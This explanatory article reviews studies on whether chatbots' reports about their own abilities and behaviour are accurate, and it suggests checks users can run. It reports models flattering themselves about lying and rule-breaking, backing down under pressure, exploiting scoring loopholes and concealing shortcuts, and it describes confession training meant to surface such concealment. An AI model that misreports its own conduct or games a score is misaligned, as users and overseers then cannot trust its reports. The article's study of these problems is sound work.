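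Someone who doubts a chatbot's claim about its limits may ask again in a new chat and be reassured by the same reply. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) studied this kind of consistency in five models from 2024. They asked each model to write some tasks it could do and others it could not. In separate requests, they then gave the model 400 tasks of each kind and asked it to attempt each one or explain why it couldn't.

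Even in the best results, a model's two judgments agreed only 80% of the time. But the models had written tasks close to what they judged to be their limits, where disagreement is more likely than in everyday use. The results therefore don't support Kale and Nadadur's conclusion that models misjudge their capabilities at least 20% of the time when answering users.

To see which way the models erred, the researchers calculated a confidence balance. They took the share of supposedly feasible tasks that a model later called infeasible (overconfidence) and the share of supposedly infeasible tasks that it later attempted (excessive caution):

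confidence balance = (overconfidence − caution) ÷ the larger of the two

The balance runs from −1 to 1. For functional limits, such as a lack of expertise or an overly complex calculation, it was 0.90 overall, so most errors overstated what the models could do. The balance shows the direction of the errors but not how common they were. GPT-4o, for example, had a balance of 1 even though its two judgments agreed on 88% of these tasks.

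For three of the five models, the most common mix-up was between a functional limit and a problem with the context, such as missing information. So if a chatbot says a task is beyond its ability, it is worth checking whether it received everything it needed.

Kale and Nadadur did not check whether the attempts succeeded, so even a perfectly consistent model could have been wrong about its limits.

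In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026), Contreras compared models' self-descriptions with people's ratings of their replies. Each model answered 300 questions about its behavior 30 times, including whether it adds unrequested disclaimers or refuses ambiguous requests. The models also replied to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of those replies for the same traits.

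The models described themselves very consistently, but their descriptions barely correlated with human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 over five traits. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Ratings by people and by other AI models correlated at 0.51, so outsiders could observe the traits.

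Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but this could be due to chance because there were only 25 models. Models that described themselves as wordy wrote barely more words than the others (a correlation of 0.12).

Asking another chatbot for confirmation may not help either. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to the user, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI models but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. The study compared the behavior of different models and did not test whether a model can predict its own failures.

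### Does the report concern this chatbot?

Even a correct self-report may only repeat what people write about chatbots in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models have self-knowledge beyond this by comparing their predictions about themselves with predictions that did not depend on such knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations of accuracy, backing down under pressure, lying, discrimination, rule-breaking and other behavior. The 12 models were six small or medium ones and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each counted twice, with reasoning on and off. Every evaluation covered a range of situations. For accuracy, these were academic subjects with 20 multiple-choice questions each. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model succeeded in each subject and checked whether the predictions rose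 and fell with the results.

The table gives the correlations between predictions and results:

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy by subject | Average of all nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Model's report about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Model's choice between two situations | +0.29 | +0.22 |
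| Model's prediction about itself, after seeing the test items | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the items | +0.62 | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured results | +0.83 | +0.53 |

When models had only a description of the subject, their reports about their own accuracy were almost worthless. Seeing the actual questions made their predictions much better, but it helped about as much when they were predicting the results of "capable AI agents in general". Other models' predictions of their own accuracy were a better guide to a model's accuracy than its own prediction was. The best guide was how well other models had done on the same subjects, which requires no self-report.

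Blandfort and Pawar warn that there was little about accuracy that only the model itself could have known. They estimated the part of the variation that was specific to one model with the formula:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation with other models' results, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given random measurement error. If r were 0.83 and c were 0.85, for example, the share would be about 0.05. The estimate for accuracy was 0.04, because mostly the same subjects were hard for each model.

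The result for accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models lack private knowledge of their abilities. But it does show that they used general knowledge poorly when given only a description. A model that knew only which subjects are hard for AI models could have come close to +0.83.

The other evaluations provide a better test of private knowledge. In one, the model played an airline's customer service agent, and a simulated customer pressed it to make changes the airline's rules forbade. About 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, but the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only +0.01. This figure is imprecise by itself because each model's correlation was based on only seven situations. Across all the evaluations, though, the predictions a model made after seeing the items matched its own behavior barely better than they matched other models' behavior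 (+0.27 compared with +0.25).

Models may still have a little self-knowledge, since the predictions they made after seeing the items added some information beyond other models' results, mainly about discrimination and backing down under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar caution that careful reading of the items could also explain this. They found no clear improvement in the leading models, but their data could not rule out a small one.

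### Controls a user can run

The same comparisons work with ordinary chatbots and the 20 tasks from the earlier example. In a separate set of new chats, the user replaces "How likely are you to get this right?" with "How likely is a capable AI chatbot to get this right?" The user also gives all 20 tasks to a second chatbot and records its results. These invented figures show what might come out:

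| Used as a prediction | "Yes" before the 12 successes | "Yes" before the 8 failures | Chance of success after "yes" | Chance of success after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer about itself | 11 | 6 | 65% | 33% |
| Its answer about chatbots in general | 11 | 5 | 69% | 25% |
| The second chatbot's results | 10 | 2 | 83% | 25% |

In the last row, "yes" means that the second chatbot succeeded at the task. The chatbot's answers about itself are no better than its answers about chatbots in general, since the first two rows differ by only one task, which is too small a difference to matter. The answers therefore give the user no reason to think the chatbot knows anything special about itself. The second chatbot's results are clearly more useful. If the same number of "yes" predictions were assigned to tasks at random, they would do at least as well only 1.5% of the time.

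A second chatbot is useful for checking only limits that models generally share, such as difficulty reading bad handwriting. It is little help in checking limits that depend on tools, because tools can differ between products.

Blandfort and Pawar's results also suggest that it is better to show the chatbot the actual task than to describe it. "Can you answer this question about tax law?", followed by the question, gives it more information than "Are you good at tax law?" The results also suggest that asking which of two tasks it is more likely to get right may work better than asking for a percentage chance of success on each.

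A user might also show the chatbot a record of its past results and ask it to predict the next ones. In the study, these predictions were more accurate on average than self-reports made without the record, but another model predicted the results better from the same record. Models also predicted no better from their own records than from other models' records. The useful information was in the record, so a user can give it to any chatbot or look for a pattern in it themselves.

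### Flattering answers

Asking a model about chatbots in general also helps because models tend to describe themselves more favorably. In six of the evaluations, a high rate meant harmful behavior, such as lying or breaking rules. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate these rates, the estimates for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than those for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points after the models had seen the test items.

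For accuracy, the shift went the other way. With only a description of the subject, models estimated their own accuracy about 7 points higher than that of AI agents in general. Both estimates were too low, by 8 points for themselves and 15 points for AI agents in general. After seeing the questions, they estimated their own accuracy 2 points higher than that of AI agents in general, and 7 points higher than it really was.

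Asking a model about AI agents in general can also produce larger errors than asking it about itself. One evaluation measured how often models chose an answer they believed was wrong because it scored higher. The average prediction was 2 points too low when the question was about the model itself and 31 points too high when it was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the correlations.

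A reply such as "I would never change a correct answer just because you objected" is no reassurance to a user. In the evaluation of backing down under pressure, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would change 0% of its correct answers in every subject. Its actual rate was above zero and differed between subjects. A user can test a chatbot by objecting to ten answers known to be right and counting how many it takes back.

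### Training for honest reports

Developers can train models to predict their own behavior better, but the training may also change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on records of its own tendency to agree with statements. All four became better at predicting this tendency, and for Llama 3.3 70B the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also shifted the tendency, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behavior.

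OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a method that teaches a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports training a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way.

Ordinary training rewards answers for a mix of qualities, which VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* lists as correctness, style and safety. This can favor an answer that hides a shortcut, so OpenAI's method adds a second output, the confession, and rewards it only for honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line". The model keeps any reward for its original answer even if the confession reveals that it cheated.

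The researchers tested the method on invented facts, ignored instructions, exploited scoring loopholes, and hidden goals, and report more honest confessions in all four areas. The trained model often confessed to things it had concealed in its main answer.

The method is weak when the model reports that nothing went wrong. A critic on the LessWrong forum page *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original answer. The critic accepts that confessions can reveal problems a person would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected, but doubts that models will stay bad at this.

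Confessions also mainly describe what a model did on a task, not what it is able to do. A model that wrongly treats an invented time as a measurement may not report the error. If a user types "confess your mistakes" into an ordinary chat, the reply may not come from the kind of training OpenAI describes.

A user can still test how reliable such replies are by giving the chatbot instructions that are easy to check. For example, they might ask for 20 product descriptions of no more than 80 words that do not mention the price, and after each one ask, "Which of my instructions, if any, did you not follow?" The user can check both instructions with a word processor. Suppose eight descriptions break a rule, and the chatbot admits this for six of them but also reports a violation in three of the 12 correct ones. The chance that a description breaks a rule is then 40% overall, 67% (6 of 9) when the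 chatbot admits a violation, and 18% (2 of 11) when it answers "none". The user could check only the descriptions with an admission if one that is too long would merely look untidy, but would have to count the words in all 20 if it would spoil the layout of a printed catalog.
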